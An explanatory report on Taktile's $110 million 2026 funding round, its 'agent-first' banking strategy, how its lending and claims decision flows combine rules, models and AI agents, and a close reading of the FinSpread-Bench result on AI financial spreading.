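# Taktile's $110 million funding round and the plan for agent-first banking

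## What did Taktile raise, and what does "agent-first" mean?

Taktile, a software company founded in Berlin and headquartered in New York, sells banks, insurers and lenders a platform for automating decisions such as whether to approve a business loan, pay an insurance claim or let a new customer open an account. AI agents now do part of this work. These are language models that work through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a database. In June 2026 the company raised $110 million in a round led by an arm of Goldman Sachs. In July its chief executive, Maik Taro Wehmeyer, gave an interview about making banks "agent-first", which means that AI agents handle routine decisions by default and, in time, the bank's dealings with its customers as well.

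### The June 2026 round

The deal was a Series C, roughly a start-up's third large sale of new shares after a small "seed" round. Growth Equity at Goldman Sachs Alternatives led it, and Taktile (2026) lists five other participants: Balderton Capital, Index Ventures, Tiger Global, Y Combinator and Dig Ventures. At least four were already shareholders, since Y Combinator's *Taktile*, a company profile from before the round, names all but Dig Ventures. Taktile did not say how much each investor put in.

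It did not give a valuation either. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Taktile raises $110 million from Goldman Sachs, Tiger Global*, an exclusive for Fortune magazine, reported that Wehmeyer declined to specify one. This is probably the number an outsider would most want, because it determines how much of the company the investors bought. $110 million would buy 22% of Taktile if it was worth $500 million after the deal, and 11% if it was worth $1 billion.

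Taktile plans to use the money to improve its AI products for complex banking and insurance work, and to expand in the United States, Latin America, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The only specific project it named is an office in São Paulo, which Wehmeyer told Grigera Naón the new capital would help open. Taktile's announcement already lists São Paulo among its offices, alongside New York, Berlin, London and Iași in Romania, so the opening must have been close or complete by then.

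Taktile's funding round became public on Wednesday, June 24, 2026. Goldman Sachs (2026) published the announcement under that date, and Fortune ran its story that morning. *Taktile Raises $110 Million to Automate High-Stakes Banking and Insurance Decisions* (2026), from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, also refers to a press release of June 24. Taktile's own web page has the same text as Goldman Sachs's but is dated June 22. That date may be left over from a draft, though Taktile has not explained it. The deal is also associated with July, but only because PYMNTS published the "agent-first" interview on July 6, after the round had closed.

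### Whose money it is

A growth-equity investor buys a stake, usually a minority one, in a private company that already has a product and paying customers and wants capital to expand. It invests later than a venture capitalist, who may back founders with little more than an idea, and unlike a buyout firm, it seldom takes control. Most of the money comes from pension funds, insurers, endowments and wealthy families, who commit it to a fund. The fund's manager chooses the companies and takes a fee and a share of the profits.

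Goldman's unit fits this description. It belongs to Goldman Sachs Asset Management, the part of the firm that invests for clients, and has put more than $13 billion into companies since 2003. Goldman did not say which fund bought the Taktile shares, or whether the bank invested any of its own money alongside its clients'.

The Next Web's *Taktile raises $110M to automate banking’s riskiest calls* (2026) described a bank putting its own money behind the tool and even paying Taktile to try it, but the two companies' announcements support neither claim. The difference between investing in Taktile and buying its software matters to anyone treating the deal as evidence about the product. An asset manager that buys shares is betting that they will rise. If Goldman's lending business had bought the software, that would mean the bank's risk officers had examined and accepted it for their own loans,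 which is a much harder test.

Taktile has not named Goldman Sachs as a customer. Its June announcement names Mercury and Monzo, which offer online banking in the United States and Britain respectively; the wholesale marketplace Faire; and Pleo, which makes software for company spending. The Goldman executives who commented on the deal spoke as investors. One of them, managing director Jade Mandel, relayed what banks and insurers "consistently tell us" about the product. Large banks sometimes forbid suppliers to name them, so the omission doesn't rule Goldman out as a customer, but there is no basis for describing it as one.

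### From machine-learning tools to agents

Wehmeyer and his co-founder, Maximilian Eber, met at Harvard. According to Index Ventures, which led the seed round, they then helped run a firm that built custom machine-learning software and grew to about a hundred people. Its clients included banks and insurers, and the founders saw how hard it was to get a working model into daily use. They started Taktile in 2020 to deal with that problem and raised the $4.7 million seed round in August 2021. At that point, the company sold a platform for running and monitoring statistical models, such as credit scores, with reports that a compliance department could read.

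The product had changed by the next round. Tech.eu's *Index Ventures and Tiger Global back Berlin-founded Taktile in $20 million round* (2022) describes software for building automated "decision flows" without complex programming. A decision flow is the fixed sequence of data requests, rules, models and human checks that a case passes through. Taktile said at the time that it powered more than 250,000 decisions a day.

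Taktile raised $54 million in its Series B in February 2025. *Taktile Secures $54M to Enable AI Adoption for Decision Making* (Gonzalez-Cadenas) gives the account of the Index Ventures partner who had backed the company since the seed round. By then the platform was delivering hundreds of millions of decisions a month, at least twenty times the 2022 rate, and its customers included the insurer Allianz and Japan's Rakuten Bank. According to the same announcement, even the most advanced language models could handle only specific parts of a complex problem. The Series C announcement sixteen months later was based on the opposite view, and the company's research arm dated the change to December 2025.

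Taktile now says it powers "millions of decisions daily", which shows that the platform can handle a high volume but is almost no evidence of how far customers trust agents. It was already making a quarter of a million decisions a day in 2022, before ChatGPT came out and well before anyone sold AI agents to banks, and those decisions ran on rules and statistical models. Taktile does not say what share of today's total involves an agent.

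Taktile changed its management after the round. In September 2026 it hired James Broadhead, an engineer who had worked at the data companies Databricks, Neon and MongoDB, as chief technology officer. Eber, who had been chief product and technology officer, became president, with responsibility for strategy, and Thomas Piani was promoted to chief product officer. The company said it had more than 200 customers.

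Taktile's stated funding total is $5 million lower than its announcements imply. The 2025 announcement gave $79 million raised to date, so another $110 million would make $189 million. But Taktile stated $184 million in June and again in September, and Pape (2026), in *Goldman leads $110M bet on Taktile's AI software*, gives the same sum as the total since 2020. Listing the rounds suggests where the difference comes from.

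| Round | Announced | Amount ($ million) | Running total | Running total without the seed round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2021 | 4.7 | 4.7 | – |
| Series A | November 2022 | 20 | 24.7 | 20 |
| Series B | February 2025 | 54 | 78.7 | 74 |
| Series C | June 2026 | 110 | 188.7 | 184 |

The 2025 total includes the seed round, while the 2026 total equals the sum of the three later rounds. Someone at Taktile most likely left out the seed money. The company has not explained the discrepancy, which is too small to affect any judgement of the deal.

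### The work in question

The decisions Taktile wants to automate belong to several occupations, and most bank customers never meet the people who do them.

Underwriting means deciding whether, and on what terms, to lend to or insure an applicant. When a small manufacturer asks for a loan, for example, an analyst collects its accounts, tax returns and bank statements and copies the figures into a standard table, a step called financial spreading. The analyst then computes credit measures, such as how many times the firm's yearly cash earnings would cover the loan payments. The results go into a credit memo, which sets out the case for and against the loan and which a credit officer or committee uses to decide. Technology Record's *From Research Assistant to agentic revolution*, an article on AI products from the ratings and data company Moody's, puts the time for one memo at up to 40 hours.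 Moody's sells software that shortens the job, so that figure is probably the slow end of the range.

Insurers do similar work when they handle claims. An examiner reads the claim, weighs the evidence of damage, checks what the policy covers and excludes, and decides whether to pay and how much.

The remaining jobs exist because of laws against financial crime. "Know your customer" (KYC) checks begin before an account opens. Moody's *KYC in context* divides them into confirming who the customer is, understanding ownership and control, assessing the risk, and monitoring the relationship over time. "Know your business" (KYB) checks do the same for companies, and are often slower because a company may belong to another company, which belongs to a third. Staff have to trace the people who ultimately own or control the business, check them against sanctions lists, and run an adverse media search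 for public reports linking the business to fraud or other wrongdoing.

Anti-money-laundering (AML) work continues for as long as an account is open. Moody's *AML in 2025* describes the three stages of laundering that AML programmes try to interrupt. Criminal money enters the financial system (placement), moves through a string of transactions that hide its origin (layering), and comes out looking like ordinary wealth (integration). Monitoring software flags unusual payments and customers, and an investigator either closes each alert or sends a suspicious activity report to the authorities. Investigators spend much of their day clearing false positives, which are alerts that turn out to be harmless.

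Banks commonly assign up to 10 to 15 percent of their full-time staff to KYC and AML alone, according to McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*.

### The $72.9 million figure

Taktile's announcement cites Moody's as saying that financial institutions spend an average of $72.9 million a year on KYC and AML operations. The Next Web repeated the claim with the same attribution.

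The attribution is doubtful. The figure is in neither of the two Moody's publications on KYC and AML described above, but it appears, to the decimal, in Fenergo's *Global Financial Institutions Struggle with Rising Client Losses and Compliance Costs* (2025). Fenergo, which sells compliance software, surveyed 600 senior decision-makers at banks, asset managers and fund administrators in Britain, the United States and Singapore in August 2025. This is a guess, but Moody's may have passed the number on, since it and Fenergo became partners in November 2025.

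British institutions in the survey reported an average of $78.4 million, American ones $72.2 million and Singaporean ones $68.2 million. The headline figure of $72.9 million is the simple mean of these three, so it gives Singapore as much weight as the United States. The averages vary more by type of institution than by country. Fenergo's *Global Fincrime Operations Trends in 2025* reports averages of $76.7 million for investment banks, $72.6 million for corporate banks, $70.2 million for asset managers and $58.9 million for commercial banks. The average for commercial banks, the group closest to the small-business lending that Taktile often talks about, is about a fifth below the headline figure.

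Smaller lenders must spend far less than that. A credit union with $2 billion in assets would have to spend 3.6% of them on compliance every year to reach $72.9 million, which is not believable. The Next Web called the sum a vast pool of manual labour, but Fenergo reports total spending on operations and does not separate salaries from software and data, so the figure doesn't show how much agents could save. It is reasonable evidence that large institutions find these checks expensive, but it should be attributed to Fenergo, which, like Taktile, sells products meant to reduce that expense.

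### What makes software an agent

Banks have automated decisions for decades. A conventional program follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, such as declining an applicant whose credit score is below 600. It cannot process a document in a format nobody foresaw. An AI agent receives a goal, such as "find out who owns this company", and a set of tools, and the language model chooses each next step based on the result of the last one. If the company register names a holding company as the owner, the agent can look up the holding company without a rule written for that case.

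Moody's *Software, AI Agents and Agentic* makes the same distinction between predefined and goal-oriented tasks, and gives an example from lending. An agent looks at a borrower's estimated probability of default. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the agent starts a deeper investigation or refers the case to a credit officer. If it is low, the agent drafts the credit memo. Only the investigating and drafting are new, because any old program can compare a number with a threshold.

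Wehmeyer gave Fortune the example of a tornado that hits a house in Minnesota. One agent reads the claim document, another interprets the information and matches it to the cover in the homeowner's policy, and a third decides whether the insurer should pay. An examiner can take weeks over the same claim. This is a sketch of how the platform could work, with no named insurer or measured result. Insurers have long used software to read forms, but leaving the payment decision to a language model is new, and it is the step that a regulator or an unhappy claimant would ask about.

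### Two meanings of "agent-first"

The term "agent-first" comes from *This CEO Just Raised $110 Million to Make Banks Agent-First*, the July interview with Wehmeyer by PYMNTS's chief executive, Karen Webster. The term combines two different ideas.

One meaning of "agent-first" is that agents make the decisions inside the bank. They do the underwriting, the KYB check or the claims assessment, and people step in for the largest or most delicate cases. The customer may notice only the speed. Wehmeyer described a small-business owner who hears back about a loan within five minutes instead of 14 days.

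The other concerns how customers reach the bank. PYMNTS reports that Wehmeyer expects conversational AI to become the main way people open accounts and apply for loans. When Webster asked whether banks might end up as infrastructure behind AI agents, Wehmeyer replied that he expected them to be "very, very agentic first and API first". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request data or actions from another. An API-first bank designs its services for other software to use, and treats its own app and website as only some of the ways customers can reach those services.

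This outward-facing idea covers two arrangements, which the interview does not distinguish. The conversational AI might be the bank's own assistant. The bank would then choose the model, test it and be responsible for what it tells people. Or it might be a general-purpose assistant that the customer already uses and sends to several banks to find the best rate. The bank would then control only the API, and would have to work out whether the software contacting it has the customer's authority to borrow money.

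A bank could adopt agents in one role without the other. A credit union could let agents underwrite loans overnight while its members still apply at the branch counter. Another bank could accept applications from customers' assistants and queue them for a human analyst. But the two roles are commercially linked, because a customer's agent can apply to ten lenders in a minute, and a lender that takes two weeks to answer will probably lose the business to one that takes five minutes. If customers start to shop this way, banks will be under pressure to automate the decision as well.

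The $110 million is for the inward-facing idea. The funding announcement covers underwriting, claims, KYC and AML inside banks and insurers. It does not use the word "agent-first" or mention customers who send software to do their banking. In the interview, Wehmeyer said a growing group of institutions already run agents in production for internal decisions, though thousands of banks remain cautious. He expected to see the agentic, API-first bank, but said its timing would depend on regulators.

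## How does Taktile's platform reach a decision?

Taktile's platform passes each application or claim through a decision flow that the bank's own staff design in advance. An AI agent can handle one or more steps, but the flow determines when the agent runs, what information it receives and where its answer goes. Taktile's *One platform to rapidly transform your decision-making* divides the software into four main parts. A Context Layer fetches data, a Decision Engine runs the flow, an AI Agent Manager holds the agents and their settings, and a Case Manager sends staff the cases that need a person.

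Most of what Taktile publishes about these parts is advertising, with little on what happens when a step fails. LoanPro, a loan-software company that Taktile lists among its integrations, has a detailed manual for the decision engine it offers lenders, which has nearly the same building blocks. LoanPro's *Node types and operators* is therefore a good guide to how such engines behave, although Taktile's may differ in the details.

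### The parts of a flow

Data connections bring in standardized data that other organizations already hold. Taktile's *Build a frontier financial institution* advertises more than 200 of them, including the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and SCHUFA, and Plaid, which lets a lender read an applicant's bank transactions. These suppliers usually charge for reports, so LoanPro puts "knockout" rules first, to reject minors or applicants from outside the lender's area before the lender pays for any data.

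Fixed rules are if-then statements, which staff can also arrange as a table of conditions and results. They are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, and Taktile's *Deterministic logic, defensible outcomes* recommends them for the most critical steps. However, a faulty rule repeats the same mistake consistently. For example, a sample rule on an applicant's age in LoanPro's manual should first confirm that the age is known, but it joins that check to the age test with "or" instead of "and", so it would reject every applicant whose age the lender knows.

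Statistical models are useful when many numbers each matter a little and nobody could write down the rule that combines them. A model trained on past loans might turn an applicant's credit history, bank balances and time in business into a probability of default. LoanPro's engine only runs the model, which the lender trains elsewhere and uploads. A scorecard is a simpler alternative in which staff choose the weights. In LoanPro's example, an applicant earns 6 points for customer type, weighted at 20%, and 4 points for loan amount, weighted at 80%, for a total of 4.4.

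Agents handle material that has no standard format. At their launch in September 2025, Taktile's agents extracted data from documents, checked businesses against their websites and the wider web, and reviewed financial statements. Taktile's *Launch with our agents, extend with yours* shows an agent returning "structured outputs", which are named fields such as "annual sales" that later rules and models can use. In LoanPro's engine, the person building the flow gives each field a type, and the step fails if the language model can't supply a value of that type. This checks only the form of the answer, so a figure of $120,000 passes even if the business didn't earn it.

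People review cases when the facts are ambiguous or the bank's policy doesn't settle the matter. The flow pauses, opens a case and waits for someone to decide. Taktile advertises that an agent hands over cases it can't resolve with high confidence, along with its findings and suggested next steps. The agent can also propose a decision, with its evidence and reasons, for a person to approve, according to Taktile's *Onboard more qualified businesses*. In G2's *Taktile Reviews*, a collection of customer ratings, one user who also resells Taktile wanted the case-management screens to be more customizable.

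The last component is the record, which Taktile says shows which model an agent called, when, with what data and with what result. The company advertises "100% traceability". LoanPro's *Create a decision flow* describes a similar history, in which a reviewer can open one application and see the intermediate result at every step. However, when LoanPro's engine repeats a sub-flow for each item in a list, such as each director of a company, it stores the outputs of every repetition but the detailed history of at most ten.

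A complete record would let a bank reconstruct what happened, which it needs to do to answer a complaint or an examiner, but it would not explain why the language model read a sentence in the accounts as it did. The *Research Agenda* from Taktile Labs, the company's research arm, calls agents based on language models "stochastic and hard to inspect", where "stochastic" means that their output can vary by chance. Taktile Labs recommends combining rules for strict policy, statistical models for familiar numerical patterns, and language models for documents and reasoning.

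### Why a lending limit belongs in a rule

Suppose a bank never lends a small business more than $250,000 without a credit committee's approval. It could put this limit in the agent's instructions in plain English, and a good model would nearly always comply. It could also write a one-line rule that sends any request above $250,000 to the committee.

The rule is a much better choice. A language model's output depends on the instruction and all the other text it is given, including whatever the applicant has written, and some applicants will write things intended to sway it. If the model applied the limit, hypothetically, 99.9% of the time, a bank that received 10,000 requests above the limit would break its own policy about ten times and would not know which ten. A rule is also easy to check, because an examiner can read it, try it at $250,000 and $250,001, and be confident about every other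 amount. Nobody can test an instruction that thoroughly, because the result may depend on the wording of the application.

Taktile leaves the choice to the customer. Taktile's *From AI Demos to AI Decisions* also advertises agents that move cases to the next step on their own. A bank that let an agent do this at the $250,000 threshold would lose the certainty the rule gave it.

Even a rule is only as reliable as the number it tests. The $250,000 limit is a hard limit because the loan amount comes straight from the application form. But many lending rules test figures that have to be calculated from the borrower's accounts, and if an agent calculates them, its mistakes can affect the rule's result.

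### One loan, step by step

The following example, including its numbers and thresholds, is invented. A wholesale bakery applies for a five-year loan of $150,000. Payments on the new loan would be $37,000 a year, and the bakery already pays $43,000 a year on older debts, for a total of $80,000. The lender's main test is the debt-service coverage ratio, which is the bakery's yearly cash earnings divided by that total.

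| Step | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Documents arrive | The bakery uploads its accounts and tax return, and rules check that nothing is missing and that the lender serves the area | Continue |
| 2. An agent spreads the accounts | It finds sales of $1,000,000 and cash operating costs of $880,000 | Cash earnings of $120,000 |
| 3. A formula computes coverage | $120,000 ÷ $80,000 | 1.5 |
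| 4. Rules test the hard limits | Coverage must be at least 1.25 and the loan at most $250,000 | Pass |
| 5. A model scores the risk | It combines the spread accounts with credit history and bank transactions | 3% chance of default |
| 6. The flow routes the case | Below 4%, approve; from 4% to 8%, send to a person; above 8%, decline | Approve |

If the bakery had earned only $88,000, its coverage would have been 1.1 and the rule at step 4 would have declined the loan before the statistical model ran. If its coverage had been good but its chance of default had been 6%, the case would have gone to an analyst. The language model does only step 2. The later steps use arithmetic, rules and a type of statistical model that banks have used for decades.

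### Where a wrong figure would surface

A missing figure is the easiest mistake to notice. If the agent can't find the bakery's operating costs, LoanPro's engine will usually record an empty value, and a later step that tries to calculate with it or compare it with a number will stop with an error. This is annoying but safe. Treating empty fields as zero to prevent these errors is dangerous, because the bakery would then appear to have no costs, cash earnings of $1,000,000, and a falsely high coverage of 12.5.

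The flow may not catch an absurd figure. If the agent drops a zero and reads sales of $100,000, cash earnings come out at minus $780,000, the coverage rule fails, and the lender turns down a sound borrower. Unless the flow's builder added a check, such as a rule that sales minus costs must match the profit printed in the accounts, the error goes unnoticed and the case looks like any other declined loan.

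The worst error is a wrong figure that looks plausible. Suppose $24,000 of the bakery's million dollars was a one-off insurance payout for a broken oven. An analyst would leave it out, because it won't recur and so can't help repay a five-year loan. Cash earnings would then be $96,000 and coverage 1.2, and the rule would decline the loan. If the agent counts the payout as ordinary sales, the numbers in the table stay the same, and the flow approves the loan with correct arithmetic and a complete record.

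The later steps offer little protection here because the rule and the model both use the figure from step 2. Comparing the bakery's sales with its bank deposits wouldn't help much either, since the payout also went into the bank account and the totals would agree. A useful check would have to identify who made each payment. Taktile advertises that its agent cross-checks documents and flags inconsistencies, which might work if the tax return lists the payout separately. Sending low-confidence cases to a person helps only if the agent gives this case low confidence.

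A bank could deal with this fairly cheaply by having an analyst spread the accounts again for a random sample of approved loans, using the original documents and without seeing the agent's version. This would show the bank how often confident answers are wrong. Figures on how often spreading agents make such mistakes would need to come from the company's benchmarks, but this kind of check would be necessary at any plausible error rate.

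### The tornado claim

In the tornado claim that Wehmeyer described to Grigera Naón, one agent reads the claim, another matches it to the policy and a third decides on payment. This example relies on agents far more than the bakery loan does. It is an illustration, not a measured result, but simple arithmetic can show a weakness in the design.

When agents work in sequence, each inherits the previous one's mistakes. If the three agents were each right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right in only about 86% of claims. The real figure could be higher, because a later agent might notice an earlier mistake, or lower, because agents built on the same language model may make the same mistakes.

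The sample claims flow on Taktile's product page is more cautious than Wehmeyer's version, in which an agent makes the final decision. It validates the claim data, fetches the policyholder's details, uses one agent to assess the damage, and then sends the claim to a fast track, a standard review or a fraud investigation. An insurer could pay small claims automatically through the fast track and have people handle the rest. That seems a more likely starting point than leaving the final decision to an agent.

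### How a bank tests a change

A new threshold, a different language model or a reworded instruction can change who gets a loan. Banks therefore test a new version before relying on it, usually starting with backtesting, which means running the new version on past cases. Alloy, which sells competing software, tells its customers to backtest whenever they consider new rules or adjusted thresholds.

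The Dutch bank ABN AMRO tried this with Taktile in a 12-week pilot in its lending to small and medium-sized companies, according to a press release of December 2, 2026, carried in Business News This Week's *ABN AMRO Partners With Taktile on AI Credit Policies*. Bank staff turned 14 credit policy standards into decision flows and tested possible changes on about 2,700 past applications. They found changes that would make more applicants eligible without increasing defaults in the historical data.

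That last finding needs care because a bank knows whether its past borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have, and those are the people a looser policy would admit. Analysts can estimate the missing outcomes from similar borrowers who did get loans, but the estimate is weakest for applicants unlike anyone the bank has accepted. The press release has no explanation of how the missing outcomes were handled in the pilot.

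According to the same release, a rule change takes 24 hours, down from six months. ABN AMRO would still have to put any change through its usual risk assessment and approval, so the 24 hours probably covers only design and testing, not this slower review.

Agents make backtesting harder. An agent with a search engine that re-examines a loan application from 2023 may find a news report of the company's bankruptcy in 2024, which would make its judgment look better than it would have been in 2023. The remedy is to limit the agent to information available on the application date. As a small version of this precaution, LoanPro recommends calculating an applicant's age from the application date rather than today's date. LoanPro's engine also lets staff replace the language model's answers with made-up ones during tests. This saves time and usage charges, but it tests only the rules around the model.

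Shadow mode avoids the problem of hindsight by running the agent on live cases alongside the bank's existing process. The bank compares the two, but only the existing process decides. PYMNTS reports that Taktile encourages customers to do this before they give an agent any authority. *Shadow Deployment*, from the documentation of another rule engine, ezrules, describes the method as a complement to backtesting because it covers new cases as they arrive.

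Shadow mode measures the agent's agreement with the bank's staff, who also make mistakes. When the agent and the analyst differ, someone has to recheck the documents to work out who was right. If the agent would have approved a loan that the analyst declined, the bank still never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid.

The only way to find out is to lend the money. In a live comparison, or A/B test, some applicants get the new version's decision and the rest get the old one's. Taktile's *Optimization Studio* lets a bank move traffic to a new version gradually, which limits the damage if that version is bad. Suppliers use different terms for these tests. Socure's *Experiments*, for example, uses "champion–challenger" to describe shadow mode, in which both versions process every case but only the champion's decision counts.

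Comparing an old and a new version on live loans is slow because, although approval rates change the same day, defaults can take a year or more to appear. Defaults are also rare, which makes differences hard to detect. If 30 of 1,000 borrowers default under the old version and 40 of 1,000 under the new one, the default rate is a third higher, but that gap could easily be due to chance. A small lender may never make enough loans to detect such a change, so the checks on individual figures matter more.

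The next step after testing is approval, for which Taktile advertises version control, sign-off procedures and permissions that restrict who can change what. In LoanPro's engine, staff can't edit a version after publishing it, so the version that runs is the one they approved. This protection is sensible, but it may conflict with Taktile's claim that its agents "continuously learn from real outcomes". If an agent's behaviour changes after approval, the earlier test results no longer fully apply. The learning may only produce suggestions that staff test and approve like any other change, which would avoid this problem. Taktile's product pages don't make this clear, so a bank should find out before it signs a contract.

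Customers seem to like the testing tools, with reservations. One G2 reviewer gave the product 4.5 out of 5 stars but mentioned "room for testing improvements" in the review's title.

### Taktile Insights

Once a version is in use, the bank has to watch how it performs. Taktile launched Taktile Insights for this on October 27, 2026. Staff type a question in ordinary language, such as why the approval rate fell last week, and the software draws a chart from the bank's decision data. They can also compare policies before and after a change, and trace a chart back to the individual decisions behind it. Taktile says staff previously had to export the data, write database queries or wait days or weeks for another team to build a dashboard.

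Therese Walsh, who works on credit risk strategy at Faire, used it to find out where customers dropped out of the application process. She asked for the number of cases in manual review each week, split by whether Faire had requested more information and whether the customer had replied. Walsh said this was much faster than building the same chart with Faire's own tools, as she had done before.

A credit team would understandably want this, but a language model can misread a question about data as easily as a set of accounts, and a chart of slightly the wrong data looks just as convincing as the right one. The link back to individual decisions is the most valuable part of the product because it lets an analyst open a few cases and check whether they belong in the chart. Taktile's announcement has no figures on how often the charts are correct.

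Insights also can't make loan outcomes arrive sooner. It can show on Tuesday that Monday's change raised approvals, but not whether the extra borrowers will repay. This matters because the platform makes changes so easy. Igor Viana, a credit analyst at MagaluPay, said in the same announcement that a policy change that used to take three to four weeks took 40 minutes in Taktile, including validation. In that time, a lender can confirm that a rule works as intended, but can't find out whether it is a good rule.

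### Build or buy?

Taktile argues that banks need more than the language models they can already rent directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It says those companies sell "raw building blocks" to engineers, while a bank needs a system that its heads of credit and fraud can understand and control. In the Taktile funding announcement, Wehmeyer said general-purpose tools are fine for simple automation but insufficient for financial decisions where mistakes can cost millions.

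Tearsheet's *How Taktile is building the operating system for AI-driven decisions* makes the argument in more detail. It says a lender needs agents that know the financial work, limits that business staff can set, a way to pass cases to people, access to financial data, and strict governance. The article's main evidence is a large, unnamed insurer that chose Taktile to deploy its agents even though it already had a formal partnership with a leading AI laboratory. This is some evidence that a laboratory's model was not enough for that insurer. But the article relies on Taktile's own statements and public sources, and discloses that its author may have a financial interest in the company.

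A bank could build the same controls itself. The coverage rule in the bakery example is one line of code. Logs, approval steps and queues for human review are ordinary business software, and large banks have plenty of all three. Some of the newer parts are for sale separately. For example, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers live comparisons of two versions of an agent that differ in their instructions, language model or tool descriptions, as *Run an A/B test with configuration bundles* explains. A bank that prefers to buy doesn't have to buy from Taktile, because LoanPro, Alloy and Socure sell software with some of the same features.

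Taktile is right that a language model with good instructions is not a safe way to approve loans. The errors in the bakery example show why a lender needs rules, records and checks around the model, but they don't show that a bank must get these controls from a specialist supplier. The choice depends mostly on cost. Someone has to maintain 200 data connections, keep the review screens working and retest the flow whenever an AI lab replaces its model. A bank with hundreds of engineers and an existing decision engine may need only to add an agent to it. A credit union with a handful of technical staff probably can't build any of this, so its practical alternative to Taktile is another supplier.

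Customers can also combine their own agents with Taktile's in one flow. A bank could build the agent that reads its borrowers' accounts, where its own lending experience matters most, and use Taktile's for the rest. It would still depend on Taktile to run its credit policy, and if it left, it would have to rebuild and retest every flow elsewhere.

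## Did AI models become good enough for lending work in December 2025?

On one task, financial spreading, AI models became more accurate than the analysts Taktile compared them with. But they had probably done so by August 2025, and spreading is only one step toward a lending decision.

### Where the claim comes from

Taktile's funding announcement describes a "breakthrough" in December 2025, when Taktile Labs found that the best AI models "had crossed a critical threshold". It says AI could now handle high-stakes decisions that banks and insurers had long reserved for human experts. Wehmeyer similarly told Fortune that agents could now outperform people at many complex tasks.

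The announcement doesn't name a study, but one result from Taktile Labs matches its claim. Klees and Eber (2026) concluded in *FinSpread-Bench* that an AI agent overtook people at financial spreading in late 2025, thanks to "models released in December". Eber co-founded Taktile, which published the result in March 2026 at the public launch of Taktile Labs.

Taktile's own account of that launch was more careful. It gave the result as "96%+ vs. 89%" for spreading and called the task "a yardstick for what's to come". The June announcement dropped this qualification and applied the finding to high-stakes decisions in general. It then went straight on to the cost of KYC and AML work, which FinSpread-Bench does not cover. (Taktile Labs has a separate test, KYBench, for part of that work.)

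### What the test measures

Klees and Eber had an agent convert 84 documents based on real underwriting cases into standard tables with 1,312 fields in total, such as a company's annual sales or short-term debt. The agent also had to pick out risks mentioned in the text, such as dependence on a few large customers, and flag documents it couldn't convert reliably.

This is harder than copying numbers. A company may list the same interest payment twice, once among its operating expenses and again where it calculates its earnings before interest, and the agent must count it only once. A note at the back of the accounts may show that part of a long-term loan is due within a year and belongs in a different field. Lenders also define some items differently, so the right answer depends on the lender.

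The main score is the field match rate, the share of fields where the agent's value equals the one expected under the lender's rules. People scored about 89%. They applied ambiguous guidelines inconsistently, overlooked notes and made typing errors.

The agent uses one language model to extract the documents' contents and another to reason about them, with tools such as a calculator. Klees and Eber changed one part at a time, so they ran 11 of the 56 possible combinations. The table compares the reasoning models, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the extraction model and every tool switched on.

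| Reasoning model | Developer | Released | Field match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | 95.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 94.3% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 94.1% |
| *Human baseline* | – | – | *about 89%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Before December 2025 | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Before December 2025 | 54.6% |
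| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Before December 2025 | 34.1% |

The choice of extraction model mattered much less. GPT-5.2 scored between 95.2% and 96.5% with each of the four extraction models Klees and Eber tried. Without the calculator, its score fell to 94.0%, mainly because of documents where it had to add figures from several months.

### Unfinished tables and wrong numbers

The two lowest scores are mostly due to incomplete tables. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to produce a complete table for 50 of the 84 documents (59.5%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed for 32 (38.1%). The scoring evidently counts every field in an incomplete table as wrong, since Sonnet's overall score of 54.6% is the share of tables it completed (61.9%) multiplied by the share of fields it matched in them (88.2%).

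Sonnet was about as accurate as a person on the documents it finished. This comparison somewhat favors Sonnet because, as Klees and Eber point out, its failures were concentrated in the most complex cases.

As in the bakery example, missing figures are easier to catch than plausible wrong ones. The best models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes are wrong numbers in complete tables.

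Some of these errors come from reading a table correctly but assigning it to the wrong period. This mistake is especially easy to make with year-to-date accounts, which cover an unfinished year. A borrower may send a mix of monthly figures and running totals, and the agent must add up the right months without counting any twice. With the strongest configuration, most of the remaining errors came from putting a correct number in the wrong field or applying the wrong convention to it. Klees and Eber single out classifying debt as short-term or long-term.

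That mistake can change a lending decision. Lenders often estimate a borrower's yearly payments from the debt due within the next 12 months. In the bakery example, cash earnings of $88,000 and payments of $80,000 gave coverage of 1.1, below the minimum of 1.25, so the lender declined the loan. If the agent classified $20,000 of those payments as long-term debt, the payments would appear to be only $60,000. The calculated coverage would rise to 1.47, and the application would pass.

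### Was it December?

The release dates don't fit the claim very well. Only one of the four models above the human baseline, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025. OpenAI released it on December 11, according to *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). Claude Opus 4.6 followed on February 5, 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives the same dates in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Taktile Labs may have tested GPT-5.2 in December, but it must have run at least part of the published comparison later.

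GPT-5 is stronger evidence against the claim. It came out in August 2025, according to IndiaNIC, a software company that also publishes technology news. It scored 94.1%, five points above the human baseline and about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months later. Klees and Eber's own table therefore contradicts their statement that beating people requires the latest generation of models.

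GPT-5 would probably have beaten the baseline in August with Gemini 2.5 Pro extracting the documents, although Klees and Eber didn't test that pair. They tested GPT-5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wasn't available in August, so its score alone doesn't rule out the December date. But GPT-5.2 did equally well with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had already released by August.

Models still improved in December. The share of wrong fields fell by about 40%, from 5.9% with GPT-5 to 3.5% with GPT-5.2. For a lender deciding whether to trust the results, that may matter more than the date when a model first beat an analyst. But the drop was part of a steady improvement, and Taktile chose where to set the threshold in its announcement.

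### From single fields to whole documents

A credit officer needs every field in a table to be right, and many tables can contain an error even when the field match rate is high. The test averages about 15.6 fields per document. If errors were independent across fields, the chance of a perfect document would be the field match rate raised to the power of 15.6.

| | Field match rate | Documents with no errors, if errors were independent |
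|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.5% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 39% |
| Human baseline | 89% | 16% |

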